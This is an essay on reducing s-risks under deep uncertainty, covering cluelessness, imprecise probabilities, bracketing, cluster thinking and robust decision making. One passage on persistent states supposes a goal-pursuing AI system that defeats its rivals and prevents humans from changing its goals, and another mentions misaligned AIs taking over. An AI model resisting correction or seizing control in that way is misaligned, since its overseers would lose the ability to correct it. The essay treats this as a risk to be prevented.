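The Center thinks research on how AI systems can cooperate is arguably a more robust choice, because it aims to prevent conflicts between them.

### Other civilizations

We can't be sure whether even humanity's survival would increase or reduce suffering. Most writing on s-risks focuses on how much suffering humans might cause. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *S-risk impact distribution is double-tailed* adds that a civilization powerful enough to cause vast suffering could probably also prevent it, for example by settling space that a crueler civilization would otherwise have taken. The possible outcomes therefore range from humans causing vast suffering to humans preventing it.

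The Center's simple model starts with *N* civilizations that together cause an amount *S* of suffering. Without further information, humanity is a random draw from this group and causes *S*/*N* in expectation. But individual cases can differ greatly from the average. A random person probably adds to the suffering of animals by eating meat, yet some people prevent much of it through advocacy, and a few enjoy causing it. The Center expects humanity to cause more suffering than it prevents, but it doesn't know how much more, partly because nobody knows whether humans will ever have neighboring civilizations.

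The Center quotes an estimate by Lukas Finnveden that other civilizations will already have settled 95% of the reachable universe by the time humans arrive. Without humans, they would eventually take about 70% of the remaining 5%, so 1.5% of the reachable universe would stay empty. The estimate relies on the self-indication assumption, a disputed principle that your existence is evidence for theories with more observers.

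These figures allow a rough test of whether human settlement reduces suffering. Let *h* be the suffering that humans would cause in each percent of the universe they settle, and *a* the suffering that others would cause there. If humans take the remaining 5%, they add 5*h* and prevent 3.5*a*, so they reduce suffering only if *h* is below 70% of *a*. Their settlement therefore makes things worse if they are exactly as harmful as the average civilization, and better if they are a third less harmful. The Center sees little basis for ranking humanity against civilizations that nobody has observed, so this test can't determine whether work that only makes extinction less likely would raise or lower suffering.

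Improving human values and cooperation looks better because it lowers *h*, which is good whatever *a* is. This assumes that better values don't also make human settlement much more likely.

### Cluelessness

Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. James Lenman used it as an objection to consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. *The Cluelessness Objection* reconstructs his argument as starting from the premise that we have no idea what the long-term effects of our actions are. Saving a child's life, for example, slightly changes when many other people meet and conceive children, and these changes spread until the whole future population consists of different people.

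*Consequentialism and Cluelessness* defends the usual reply, which is to judge actions by their expected consequences. If you have no reason to think the different population will be better or worse than the original one, the effect on who exists adds nothing to the expected value, and saving the child is still good. Hilary Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless. She worries about complex cluelessness, in which there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects and no obvious way to weigh them. Seat belts and alignment research both seem to be examples.

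The philosopher Andreas Mogensen compares a charity that provides malaria nets with one that grants wishes to critically ill children. The nets look far better, but the choice becomes hard because saving lives increases the population, which could speed up economic growth or use up natural resources. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) put invented numbers on this choice. The nets are worth 10 units to a child and the wish 1. Future generations get −100 units if resources run out and 50 if they don't.

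If the donor grants the wish, the chance that resources run out is 30%, and the expected value is 1 − 30 + 35 = 6. If she buys the nets, the chance is *p*, somewhere between 30% and 80%, and the expected value is 60 − 150*p*, which ranges from 15 to −60. The nets are better only if *p* is below 36%. A single donation can't change the probability this much, but tiny changes create the same problem if the future is large enough.

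### Ranges instead of best guesses

Greaves, Mogensen, and Kollin and colleagues represent this kind of ignorance with imprecise probabilities. A person has a set of probability distributions, each compatible with her evidence, instead of one credence for each event. One option is better than another if its expected value is at least as high on every distribution in the set and higher on at least one. If each option has the higher expected value on some distribution, neither is better. A rule called maximality permits any option unless another available option is better, so the donor may buy the nets or grant the wish.

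A hypothetical project lowers one s-risk by 0 to 0.2 percentage points and raises another, equally bad one by 0 to 0.2 points. Its net effect could be anything from a 0.2-point fall to a 0.2-point rise. The project is good on some probability distributions and bad on others, so maximality permits both doing it and not doing it.

Someone who insists on a single best guess always gets an answer. If she guesses that the project lowers the first risk by 0.11 percentage points and raises the second by 0.10, the total risk falls by 0.01 points. With 10^25 potential victims, the project then spares 10^21 beings in expectation. If she had guessed 0.10 and 0.11 instead, stopping the project would have been as urgent as supporting it is under the first pair of guesses. It is hard to imagine evidence that could show which pair is more accurate.

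If both of her guesses are 0.10, the project is exactly neutral, so she should do it if it would also spare 1,000 beings for certain. With the ranges, she would still have no answer after adding that benefit, because it is tiny compared with a possible harm of 2 × 10^22 victims.

The ranges assume that the two effects are unconnected. If the harm from raising the second risk can never exceed half the good the project does, the net effect runs from no change to a fall of 0.2 points, and the project is better than doing nothing. A researcher might therefore learn more by studying how the effects are linked than by measuring each more precisely.

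Maximality is also sensitive to outliers. If the project's net effect ranged from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 0.001, maximality would give the same answer as before, although nearly the whole range favors the project. Magnus Vinding suggests instead measuring how strongly the range favors an option. One of his measures divides the difference between two options' midpoints by the sum of their half-widths. The symmetrical project scores 0 compared with doing nothing. If the range runs from a fall of 0.2 to a rise of 0.05, the midpoint is a fall of 0.075 and the half-width is 0.125, so the project scores 0.6. If the rise is at most 0.001, it scores 0.99.

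This seems closer to how a sensible person would react, but it depends on knowing where the range ends. Jesse Clifton, who co-wrote the paper on bracketing, objects that in practice these boundaries are "hopelessly fuzzy". In the example, whoever invented the project chose them.

### Consequences nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk argues that the problem is worse than disagreement about probabilities. In a series of posts that includes DiGiovanni (2025), *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, he points out that many consequences have never occurred to anyone, and that people understand many others only in outline. He calls this unawareness. For example, "misaligned AIs take over" covers an enormous variety of futures, some far worse than others.

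*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni 2026) condenses the argument into three premises. First, to prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, you need a reason to expect that an idealized version of yourself, who could add up all the consequences, would find that the first has higher expected value. Second, if your understanding of the consequences is too coarse, you have no such reason. Third, your understanding is that coarse for every pair of actions. DiGiovanni concludes that impartial altruism never justifies preferring one action to another. People still have other reasons to be honest and compassionate, so it doesn't follow that nothing matters.

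Tomasik once assumed that the unknown effects cancel out, but DiGiovanni replies that not knowing their overall direction doesn't make the good and bad ones exactly symmetrical. When people discover a new consequence, it should change their beliefs about the ones they haven't discovered. A commenter on *Cluelessness* found this encouraging, because people who know which way their estimates are biased can correct them and so aren't clueless. That's true, but a discovery can show that earlier estimates were unreliable without showing whether the next one will be too high or too low.

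Another objection is that people are also unaware of many things in everyday life, and nobody thinks they are clueless about what to do. DiGiovanni answers that people can trust their judgment when they understand the mechanisms well and have often succeeded in similar situations. Neither is true of a project's total consequences, and people who try to improve the world impartially have repeatedly found considerations that changed whether their work seemed to help or harm. This seems a fair description of s-risks, where the theory is young and nobody has observed a success. It's less clear how well someone must understand a situation to act on it, and a lot of ordinary politics may be close to that threshold.

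In August 2026, an effective altruism forum held a competition for critiques of his argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that it drew 76 essays. Elliott Thornley won by arguing that even someone with imprecise probabilities can justify some preferences. Suppose she has two distributions and three projects, with these expected benefits:

| | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 |
|---|---|---|
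| Project A | 10 | 0 |
| Project B | 0 | 10 |
| Project C | 4 | 4 |

No two of A, B and C are comparable. But tossing a coin to choose between A and B has an expected benefit of 5 on both distributions, so it is better than C whichever distribution is right. She can therefore rule out C, even though it looks like the cautious choice.

Clifton, one of the judges, liked the argument but doubted that it offers much guidance, because a project that is best on one distribution may be terrible on another. Staying in a job at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one, while leaving to campaign for a pause in AI development might be best on another. He also doubted that people can tell in practice which projects are best on some distribution and which on none. The judges, who also included Mogensen and DiGiovanni, said that the essays had not changed their minds significantly, and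 they withheld an additional prize of up to $50,000. Since DiGiovanni was judging critiques of his own argument, their verdict is only weak evidence that the critiques fail.

### Setting aside the effects you are clueless about

Many people would buy the malaria nets anyway, because they think they should act on the effects they can assess and ignore the rest. Kollin and colleagues turn this intuition into two rules. In bottom-up bracketing, you set aside each beneficiary for whom it's unclear which option is better, and add up the effects on everyone else. In the donation example, you set aside future generations, compare the 10 units from the nets with the 1 unit from the wish, and buy the nets.

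Bottom-up bracketing can recommend an option that is certain to be worse overall. Suppose that one of two events will happen, and you have no idea which. The three numbers in each cell are the benefits to three people:

| | Event 1 | Event 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1, 10, 0 | 1, 0, 10 |
| Option B | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 20, 0 |

B produces a total of 20 whatever happens, and A only 11. But the second and third people might each do better under either option, so you set them aside. That leaves only the first person, who prefers A. Kollin and colleagues therefore favor top-down bracketing. Under this rule, you find the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom one option is clearly better, and if the same option is better for all of these groups, you choose it. Here the largest group is all three people, so you choose B.

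Both rules can rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C, and C above A. The paper proposes a way to make a series of choices without losing value through such circles. It also concludes that bracketing favors helping beings in the near term over trying to shape the far future, which would count against most s-risk work.

Neither rule helps with the project that lowers one s-risk and raises another. The project is clearly good for the possible victims of the first s-risk and bad for those of the second, so there is nobody to set aside, and the total effect on both groups is still indeterminate. Adding a sure benefit for 1,000 beings alive today doesn't change that. DiGiovanni is similarly pessimistic about malaria nets, which seem good for some people in the far future and bad for others. Kollin and colleagues get a clear answer partly because they treat all future generations as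 one beneficiary.

A reader of *Bracketing cluelessness*, a forum post about the paper, worries that people who follow these rules may never learn about the subjects they set aside. Someone who works only on malaria because it is unclear whether s-risk projects do more good than harm will do nothing to find out. She could still fund research, but only if she thought the research itself had a determinate benefit, and its main benefits would come in the far future.

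### States that would last

Longtermists answer that people can try to influence which persistent state the world enters, without tracing an action's effects through thousands of years. A persistent state is one the world would stay in for a very long time. Greaves and MacAskill make this argument for longtermism in general, and the Center on Long-Term Risk applies it to s-risks. If one state is much more prone to s-risks than another, and certain work makes the safer one more likely, then the only uncertainty that matters is about what happens before the world enters one of them.

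An action's long-run effect may be easier to predict if the world soon enters a lasting state. Suppose that in every century there is a 10% chance that events reverse the direction of an effect. The chance that a good change is still doing good is then about 50.6% after 20 centuries, but 90% if the world enters a lasting state after one century. Someone who maximizes expected value might still act on the 0.6-point edge over even odds, but she would need to be sure that reversals are less likely than not.

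The Center's main example of something that could cause such a state is AI. An AI system that pursues goals has a reason to make sure its later versions share them. If the first system able to defeat its rivals also prevented humans from changing its goals, those goals could shape the future for as long as the system lasted. People might therefore reduce s-risks by keeping cruel goals out of AI systems now, without predicting much of what happens later.

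But knowing that a state would persist isn't enough to tell whether it would increase or reduce suffering. Human extinction is about as persistent as a state can be, yet its effect on total suffering is still unclear because of the argument about other civilizations. The Center admits that it may be very hard to tell which states are more prone to s-risks, and to prevent a gradual drift into a bad state.

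Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, rejects Greaves's suggestion that people should respond to complex cluelessness by working on the long term. He thinks the effects of serious attempts to shape the far future are inherently hard to predict, which makes these attempts more prone to backfiring than attempts to do good in the near term. For s-risks, his objection seems strongest against large projects that many people would react to, such as a campaign to stop a rival country from building powerful AI. It seems weaker against narrow technical changes, such as safeguards against near misses.

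### Leaving the decision to later generations

Another option is to help future people, who will know more, prevent s-risks. Tomasik compares anyone who acts only on today's knowledge to Socrates trying to work out if the Higgs boson exists. Socrates couldn't have answered it, but he could have encouraged people to think. Similarly, an altruist in 1800 who bet on one specific issue for the coming centuries would almost certainly have picked the wrong one, but could have guessed correctly that peace, philosophical reflection and good institutions would matter.

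Tomasik worries more that future people will care about different things than that they will be unintelligent. This is a particular problem for someone who prioritizes reducing suffering, because a wiser civilization might still spread life, and suffering with it, throughout the galaxy. He thinks more wisdom is probably good even from that person's point of view, because wiser people might be more sympathetic to it and should see the advantages of compromising with minorities. He admits this conclusion is more tenuous for people with unusual values.

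The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests a more specific version, promoting norms against actions that risk immense suffering. Such norms wouldn't require future people to share a suffering-focused view, and it is hard to see how they would make s-risks more likely. But they might do little against a ruler who ignores norms, and a future generation can't use its better information if someone has already locked in a bad state.

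Tomasik denies that helping people understand an issue before acting on it is a form of risk aversion. On many specific issues, an action is about as likely to do harm as good, so its expected value is close to zero. He thinks that improving people's understanding first is the best way to find an action with a higher expected value.

### Chess and s-risks

Vinding (2022), in *Radical uncertainty about outcomes need not imply (similarly) radical uncertainty about strategies*, thinks people are too quick to conclude that they don't know what to do because they don't know what will happen. Chess players can't predict how a game will unfold, but they know that losing pieces without good reason is a mistake. Politicians, athletes and engineers are in the same position. He accepts that aims covering all sentient beings involve more uncertainty about both outcomes and strategies than winning a game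 does, but he expects the uncertainty about strategies to remain smaller. He notes that in many video games, it would still be sensible to gather resources, learn more and strengthen your position however large the map was.

Vinding proposes three strategies for reducing suffering that he considers similarly robust: expanding the movement of people who work on it, promoting concern for suffering, and promoting cooperation.

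Chess players, however, learned the value of their pieces from huge numbers of finished games. They have both the understanding and the record of success that DiGiovanni asks for, but nobody has watched a future play out to the end and then tried again with a different strategy. The comparison still shows that unpredictable outcomes alone don't make people clueless. Growing a movement could probably backfire in more ways than promoting cooperation, because a larger movement might spread ideas that a malicious person could use. Vinding himself warns against complacency about strategies that look promising but turn out to be harmful.

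In *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, Vinding also considers what to do if we are completely clueless about the long term, although he doubts that we are. He imagines a general who could stop his soldiers from torturing people but can't work out the consequences over all time. He argues that a compassionate person would stop the torture anyway, so virtue can guide someone when theories about consequences don't.

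In an earlier essay, he shows how a committed consequentialist could reach a similar conclusion. Suppose she gives 95% credence to a view that counts all consequences equally and 5% to one that counts only those she can realistically assess. If she is clueless about the total, the first view recommends nothing, so she can follow the second without contradicting the first. But if the first view favored one option even slightly, its much larger stakes could outweigh the second view, unless she compared the two in a way that ignores stakes.

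The second view would also change which s-risks matter to her. In one of Vinding's illustrations, which discounts the more distant future, 99% of the value that people can influence lies within the next 700 years. In another, which allows for expansion into space, virtually all of it lies within 10,000 years. A cruel dictatorship that begins this century would count almost fully in either illustration. Suffering spread across the Milky Way would count for very little, because the galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across and no one could settle most of it within 10,000 years.

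## How can causes be ranked by robustness or qualitative judgement?

A funder who distrusts every s-risk estimate she has seen, including its sign, can still compare causes without turning everything into one expected value. Several procedures allow this, each using different inputs. Some end in a choice, while others produce a shortlist or a description of the circumstances in which each option is best.

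### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Karnofsky contrasts two ways of making decisions in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). In sequence thinking, a person breaks the decision into a chain of questions, makes a best guess at each, and accepts whatever conclusion the guesses imply together. Most expected value calculations work like this. In cluster thinking, a person looks at the decision from several perspectives, such as expert opinion or the track record of similar projects, notes which option looks best from each, and gives more weight to the more robust perspectives. By "robust" Karnofsky means, roughly, that his view would probably stay the same if he had more information and more time to think.

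He compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one whose research might make space colonization more likely. A sequence thinker estimates how many lives each saves per dollar, then adjusts for uncertainty. She halves the vaccine charity's estimate twice, once for overstated evidence and once for doubts about competence. She cuts the space charity's estimate by 95% because it is speculative, then by 75% for competence, by 80% because experts seem to prefer the vaccines, and by another 95% because charities like the vaccine one have a better record. This leaves a quarter of the vaccine charity's estimate and 1/8,000 of the space charity's. The space charity still comes out ahead if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as high, which is easy to reach with a large enough future population.

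Given the same facts, a cluster thinker counts the space calculation as one point in that charity's favor, but gives it little weight because it is so uncertain. She finds that the other perspectives favor the vaccines. Karnofsky calls this "sandboxing" the uncertain perspective. An uncertain argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as global poverty gets no more weight than an uncertain argument that it is ten times as promising.

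With invented weights, the same procedure could compare s-risk research with campaigns for caged hens. Suppose a funder gives 15% of the weight to an expected value calculation, 20% to neglectedness, 35% to track records and 30% to expert opinion. If the first two favor s-risk research and the others favor hens, hens win by 65 to 35. The score is the same whether an s-risk would have 10^25 victims or 10^45. Only evidence that makes the calculation more trustworthy, or changes one of the other verdicts, can move it. (Karnofsky doesn't use explicit weights, and says he finds it hard to describe how he weighs things.)

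One of his reasons for trusting this method is that a single bad guess can badly distort an estimate made by multiplying many probabilities. The economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, has ten steps, and he gives each a probability of 50% to 80%. At 65% each, the chance that all ten hold is 1.3%. If one of them should have been 1 in 100,000, the chance falls to about 1 in 5 million.

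Karnofsky also points out that successful forecasters combine several models and don't let any one dominate. If one component of a forecasting system differed from the rest by a factor of 10^10, its builders would suspect a coding error. This reasoning applies less well to causes than to elections, because election forecasters can score their models against results, and one cause really could be 10^10 times as important as another.

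Karnofsky's other example is a drunk person who reasons that jumping from a height has a high expected value. Any discount she applies for being drunk comes from the same impaired brain, so she is safer with a fixed limit on how far an odd argument can take her. Karnofsky grants that the analogy fits less well the more rational someone is than other people, but adds that people easily overestimate how much more rational they are.

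Cluster thinkers often also practice what Karnofsky calls regression to normality, which means demanding more robust support for an argument the stranger its implications are. He admits that this can encourage people to conform to very bad beliefs. It also led him at first to resist several ideas he now considers extremely important, including some effective altruists' views on global catastrophic risks, because they looked like naive chains of logic. He changed his mind after learning how much work had gone into them.

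### Cluster thinking about s-risks

Baumann doubts that cluster thinking counts against s-risk work overall, because several separate reasons support it. He acknowledges the obvious objections that strong longtermism strikes many people as wrong and that they distrust speculative or fanatical conclusions.

Prioritizing s-risks may seem odd to most people even if it is right, because few people apply expected value to moral questions or care about future beings as much as present ones. S-risk research also takes rare skills and a taste for abstract questions, so people who have both may do more good there than elsewhere. Some biases may lead people to undervalue this work. People may dismiss s-risks because thinking about them is depressing. They also tend to prefer helping 10 out of 10 to helping 10 out of 100, so cutting suffering from 10 units to 0 feels better than cutting it from 100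 to 90. But people also overestimate how much they control and tend to treat a plausible assumption about the future as if it were certain, which may lead them to overrate s-risk work.

Some of these arguments are weaker than they seem. The claim that most people don't reason with expected values explains away an objection, but it isn't a separate perspective from the expected value argument, so a careful cluster thinker would count them as one. Rare skills are a reason for particular people to choose this work, not for a funder to rank the cause higher. Baumann's conclusion that s-risks are a moderate priority is roughly what cluster thinking would suggest.

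### Risk factors and proxies

Karnofsky advises anyone trying to persuade a cluster thinker to make their argument less uncertain. That is hard for a single s-risk scenario, because every scenario is speculative. It may be easier for a risk factor, a condition that makes many s-risks more likely or more severe. Disaster planners already think in terms of risk factors. Bad government, for example, doesn't cause an earthquake, but it can make the damage much worse.

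In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks*, Baumann names four:

- **Advanced technology.** A civilization that can't settle space or run digital minds can only cause so much suffering.
- **Too little effort at prevention.** People may not see the danger in time, may skip precautions because they are racing a competitor, or may not care about the victims.
- **Weak security and law enforcement.** Some people will want to cause harm, and nobody may be able to stop them.
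- **Polarization.** Groups whose values have little in common find it harder to compromise, and are more likely to end up in escalating conflicts.

On the third factor, Baumann thinks strong defenses may be a bigger problem for s-risks than weapons that favor the attacker, because a ruler whom nobody can invade can do what he likes to the beings in his own territory. Analysts of war usually worry about weapons that favor the attacker, since these reward striking first.

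Baumann guesses that a world with all four factors is more than four times as bad as a world with one, because a society that works well in other ways can partly make up for a single problem. Suppose each factor triples the probability of an s-risk, so that all four together make it 81 times as high. Eliminating any one of them would reduce that to 27 times, so someone who can't tell which factor matters most would lose little by picking the one she can do the most about. Weakening all four so that each only doubles the probability would reduce it further, to 16 times. That supports a suggestion on an effective altruism forum that people should try to keep many risk factors at fairly safe levels instead of trying to eliminate one.

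The same forum writer proposes turning risk factors into positive proxies, which are goals to promote instead of dangers to reduce. The list includes Vinding's three strategies of building a movement, promoting concern for suffering and promoting cooperation. It also includes AI systems that are less likely to cause s-risks even in the worst conditions, such as an escalating conflict, and safeguards against malevolent people. The reasons are mostly practical. Few people can stay motivated by making something they will never see slightly less likely, but a concrete project can show progress, and people with other priorities may join in.

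A proxy's usefulness depends on its link to s-risks, though, and these links are guesses too. Baumann mentions in a footnote that more compassion might increase agential s-risks, those caused on purpose. He doesn't explain why, but one possible reason is that threats to cause suffering work best against people who care about suffering. The forum writer says there is no consensus on the best proxies, and warns against pursuing a proxy so hard that it stops serving the real goal.

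This procedure produces a shortlist of things to work on, but it doesn't rank them or show whether any of them is a better use of money than a hen welfare campaign. Baumann leaves open how likely each factor is and how best to reduce it.

### Testing plans against many futures

Engineers and policy analysts have a more formal way of choosing when they can list plausible futures but can't say how likely each one is. They call this situation deep uncertainty. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, developed a method for it called robust decision making. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, illustrate it with a study of climate policy by Robalino and Lempert, which went roughly like this:

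1. They built a computer model in which a varied population makes decisions about energy. These decisions affect the economy and the climate, which then affect later decisions.
2. They chose three policies to compare: a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-saving technology, and both together.
3. They gave each uncertain quantity a plausible range. For example, the figure for how strongly energy costs affect economic growth could be anywhere from 0 to 0.1.
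4. A search algorithm picked 1,611 combinations of values to stand for the rest, and the researchers then varied the five quantities that mattered most.
5. In each scenario, they calculated each policy's regret, meaning how much worse it did than the best policy for that scenario.
6. They searched the full set of possibilities for cases where their recommendation failed. If an analyst finds such cases, she can use them to design a better policy and start again.

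The combined policy can work better than a tax alone if people's preferences differ and if new technologies either get cheaper with scale or people learn from using them. The researchers also mapped which policy was best for different probabilities of severe climate damage and of an economy that meets these conditions. The combination was better when both probabilities were moderate or large. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* describes the same cycle for flood walls and recommends using the first round of results to find wall designs that nobody had considered.

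Nobody could run this study for s-risks today. The climate model used some well-established numbers, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air before industrialization, and researchers had at least some data on how energy prices affect growth. There is no comparable model of how digital minds would fare under different governments. An s-risk researcher could still do the last step qualitatively, by looking for futures in which her preferred project fails.

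Many people who use the method recommend a rule called robust satisficing. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) describes it as asking what outcome would be good enough, then looking for the option that achieves it in the widest set of circumstances. Mogensen and Thorstad adapt this to someone who holds a set of probability distributions instead of one. An option's score is the share of those distributions on which its expected value is good enough, and she chooses the option with the highest score. A single distribution therefore adds only its share to an option's score, whereas under maximality it could be enough to keep the option permissible.

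Mogensen and Thorstad use an analogy to voting to explain why we should look for options that are good enough instead of counting how often each option is the best. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a combined tax and subsidy and 40% prefer a tax alone. If someone adds a second, slightly different combined policy, the 60% may split evenly, and the tax wins with 40%. If voters can instead approve every policy they find acceptable, most people who approve of one combined policy will approve of the other, and the tax no longer wins just because a similar policy was added. Similarly, listing two similar plans for preventing war shouldn't make both look worse than a plan for something else.

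### Two actions and several kinds of robustness

"Robust" can mean several things, and different meanings can lead to opposite choices. Suppose action A is a project against one specific s-risk, and action B promotes cooperation between countries. The numbers are invented and measure units of suffering prevented, so a negative number means the action makes things worse.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
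|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 100 | 0 | −20 |
| Action B | 20 | 15 | 10 |

In scenario 1, someone who chose B would regret it by 80 units. Someone who chose A would regret it by 15 units in scenario 2 and 30 in scenario 3. These are the results under seven rules:

| Rule | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average, with equal weights | 26.7 | 15 | A |
| Best worst case | −20 | 10 | B |
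| Smallest maximum regret | 30 | 80 | A |
| Smallest maximum regret, as a share of the best result possible | 300% | 80% | B |
| At least 10 units in the most scenarios | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | B |
| At least 25 units in the most scenarios | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A |
| Higher expected value on the most probability assignments | 61% | 39% | A |

Robust decision makers use both versions of regret, and the two give different results here. A's loss of 30 units in scenario 3 is small next to B's loss of 80 in scenario 1, but large compared with the 10 units that were achievable in scenario 3. The two versions of "good enough" give different results because of where the decision maker chooses to set the threshold. The last rule, which Starr proposed, gives equal weight to every way of dividing the probability among the three scenarios.

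These rules also respond differently to astronomical stakes. If A prevented only 40 units in scenario 1, the average, the ordinary maximum regret and Starr's rule would all switch to B. If it prevented a billion, all three would overwhelmingly favor A, so adopting one of them doesn't avoid relying on speculative numbers. Choosing the best worst case favors B however large A's success could be. That rule is also very cautious, and would reject a project almost certain to prevent an s-risk if it did slightly worse than B in one unlikely scenario.

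Regret also depends, oddly, on which other options are available. If we add an action C that yields 0, 0 and 100, the maximum regret is 120 for A, 90 for B and 100 for C. The rule then switches from A to B, although neither has changed and nobody chooses C. Mogensen and Thorstad advise against using regret to define a satisfactory outcome.

It may be more useful to find the probabilities at which the choice changes, as Robalino and Lempert did. A has the higher expected value whenever scenario 1 is more than about 27% likely, and B does whenever it is less than about 16% likely. Between those thresholds, the choice depends on how likely the other two scenarios are. Someone who is sure that scenario 1 is between 30% and 70% likely can choose A without settling on a number. But if A prevents a billion units in scenario 1, the thresholds fall to about 1 in 33 million and 1 in 67 million, and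 hardly anyone can say whether the probability of an s-risk scenario is above or below them.

### Agreement between moral views

A project can also be robust because people with different values agree that it is good. Lempert and colleagues want a robust strategy to do reasonably well on different measures of value and in different futures, though Mogensen and Thorstad leave aside the different measures of value. For s-risks, Baumann gives the examples of improving the political system and reducing malevolence. People who disagree about longtermism, or about how much suffering matters compared with happiness, can often support both projects without first settling their disagreement.

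One qualitative method is to list some projects and some moral views, judge whether each project looks good or bad on each view, and keep the projects that no view opposes. This avoids the two-envelopes problem because you don't have to compare the size of one view's gain with another's.

Work that only prevents extinction fails this test, since some people who prioritize suffering expect survival to increase suffering. The forum writer who proposed positive proxies describes a lottery in which some tickets are s-risks. Preventing extinction adds tickets, while reducing s-risks improves the ones we already have. People with almost any view should welcome that improvement if nothing else changes.

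Economic growth is a harder case. The philosopher Nick Beckstead considers it very likely good for the far future, partly because rising living standards tend to make societies more tolerant and cooperative. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik accepts that growth has these effects but doubts they outpace the dangerous technology that growth also speeds up. His own list of robustly good aims includes cooperation and effective institutions but leaves out growth and technology. Because this dispute is mostly about facts, two people with the same values could have it, so agreement between moral views doesn't remove uncertainty about what a project will do.

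The result also depends on which views someone includes. If she adds one on which only her own country's power matters, cooperation may fail the test, and if she adds enough unusual views, nothing will pass. But if she excludes unusual views, one on which digital minds matter might be among the first she drops.

### Weighing risks without one moral theory

Knutsson uses a different kind of qualitative procedure, drawn from the ethics of risk, which asks who bears a risk, whether they consented and who benefits. He also asks who makes the decision and what else people could have done with the same effort.

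In one of his examples, someone is badly injured and will be in chronic pain without urgent treatment. It seems right to drive them to the hospital a little less carefully than usual, even though this slightly endangers pedestrians. Driving that way only to make somebody's pleasure more intense would be unjustifiable, because the pedestrians would bear the risk for someone else's pure benefit.

Knutsson thinks that settling space to create happy lives resembles the second kind of driving. Future people can't consent to the risk of extreme suffering. The victims in a terrible future would also probably be different individuals from the happy people in a good one, since the two futures would have diverged long before. So the victims would bear the risk while others stood to benefit. He concludes that people who want to prevent extinction or create happy lives should generally stick to measures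 that reduce, or at least don't increase, the risk of severe suffering on a large scale.

Reducing s-risks mostly avoids these problems, since it doesn't expose anyone to harm for the sake of a pure benefit. He expects the main objection to it to be that something else deserves the effort more, such as people in pain today. He looks for work that does both, and suggests helping the victims of wars of aggression in a way that also strengthens their ability to defend themselves. This would relieve suffering now, and might discourage later wars by making aggression less rewarding. He also recommends moral improvement, by which he means encouraging traits such as compassion, caution, a sense of fairness and contentment. (The last might weaken the drive to create ever more beings.)

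An advantage of Knutsson's analysis is that people don't need to agree on whether an s-risk has a 1% or a 0.01% chance of happening. But applying his rule requires knowing whether a measure increases the risk, and cluelessness makes that hard to know. For example, helping a country defend itself could also prolong or escalate a war. And people who think creating happy lives is very important will probably not accept that pure benefits count for so little. Knutsson doubts that positive value exists at all, although he says his argument doesn't depend on this.

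### Do the scenarios bring probabilities back in?

Choosing which scenarios to count can have the same effect as assigning them probabilities, even if the procedure doesn't use probabilities explicitly. Suppose an analyst replaces scenario 3 with four slightly different versions of it, all with the same results. There are now six scenarios, and the equal-weight average falls to 3.3 for A and 12.5 for B, so B wins. She has in effect raised the probability of scenario 3 from one third to two thirds, although nothing about the world has changed.

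Splitting a scenario doesn't change which option has the best worst case, but the result does depend on which scenarios someone includes. If she adds a fourth scenario in which A does 20 units of harm and B does 30, the option with the best worst case becomes A. For s-risks, the most important judgment might be whether an extreme scenario is plausible enough to include, which is a judgment about its probability.

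Mogensen and Thorstad take this objection seriously, noting that an early measure of robustness from 1972 gives the same results as treating all scenarios as equally likely and assigning acceptable outcomes a value of 1 and all others 0. They offer a partial reply for the version that uses a set of probability distributions. If the evidence doesn't single out any distribution as correct, then the set isn't a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true, and an option's share of the set is not a probability. They aren't sure how many people this will persuade, and they find the objection harder to answer for scenarios, because exactly one future will happen.

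Another defense is that robust decision making was never meant to avoid probabilities altogether. One forum commenter says its purpose is to stop people from making large changes to their plans because of a highly speculative estimate. This seems the better defense. An analyst who reports that A is better if scenario 1 is more than 27% likely uses probabilities openly without claiming to know how likely scenario 1 is.

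Nobody can show that these methods produce better decisions in the long run. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the methods are only a few decades old, while the policies chosen with them will have effects for much longer. Existing studies examine how decision makers use the methods and what they think of them. The case for robustness therefore rests largely on intuition, as the case for rejecting fanaticism often does.

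### Bland and crowded options

Aims that nearly everyone supports tend to have money already. If each doubling of a field's funding buys the same amount of progress, as 80,000 Hours assumes, an extra dollar does a thousandth as much good in a field with $10 billion as in an equally important one with $10 million. An s-risk funder who gives to international cooperation because it is robust could add almost nothing.

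Fewer people work on causes that rest on unusual values, which would favor narrower work, such as safeguards against near misses in AI, over general support for peace. Beckstead similarly thinks that broad approaches to shaping the far future look more robust, but that a well-executed targeted one might achieve far more. Baumann considers it particularly robust to save and invest money until better opportunities appear. Even this very general strategy would fail if a terrible state became permanent before anyone spent the money.

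A funder can partly avoid this problem by choosing a neglected part of a popular aim. Many organizations promote good government, but probably few of them study how to keep sadistic people out of power. But the narrower the project, the less it benefits from the general agreement that made the aim look robust.

### Is robustness only risk aversion?

In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik says he is still maximizing expected value when he prefers robust projects, even if a skeptic might think he is giving up the larger benefits of riskier work out of fear of causing harm. He defends improving people's understanding first in the same way. Someone who only wanted to be sure of doing good could play chess with the residents of a home for the elderly. That is admirable and almost free of risk, but he doesn't think it has the highest expected value. Staking everything on a detailed guess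 about how the far future will unfold doesn't have the highest expected value either. More risk brings a higher expected return only if someone has already ruled out the bad gambles.

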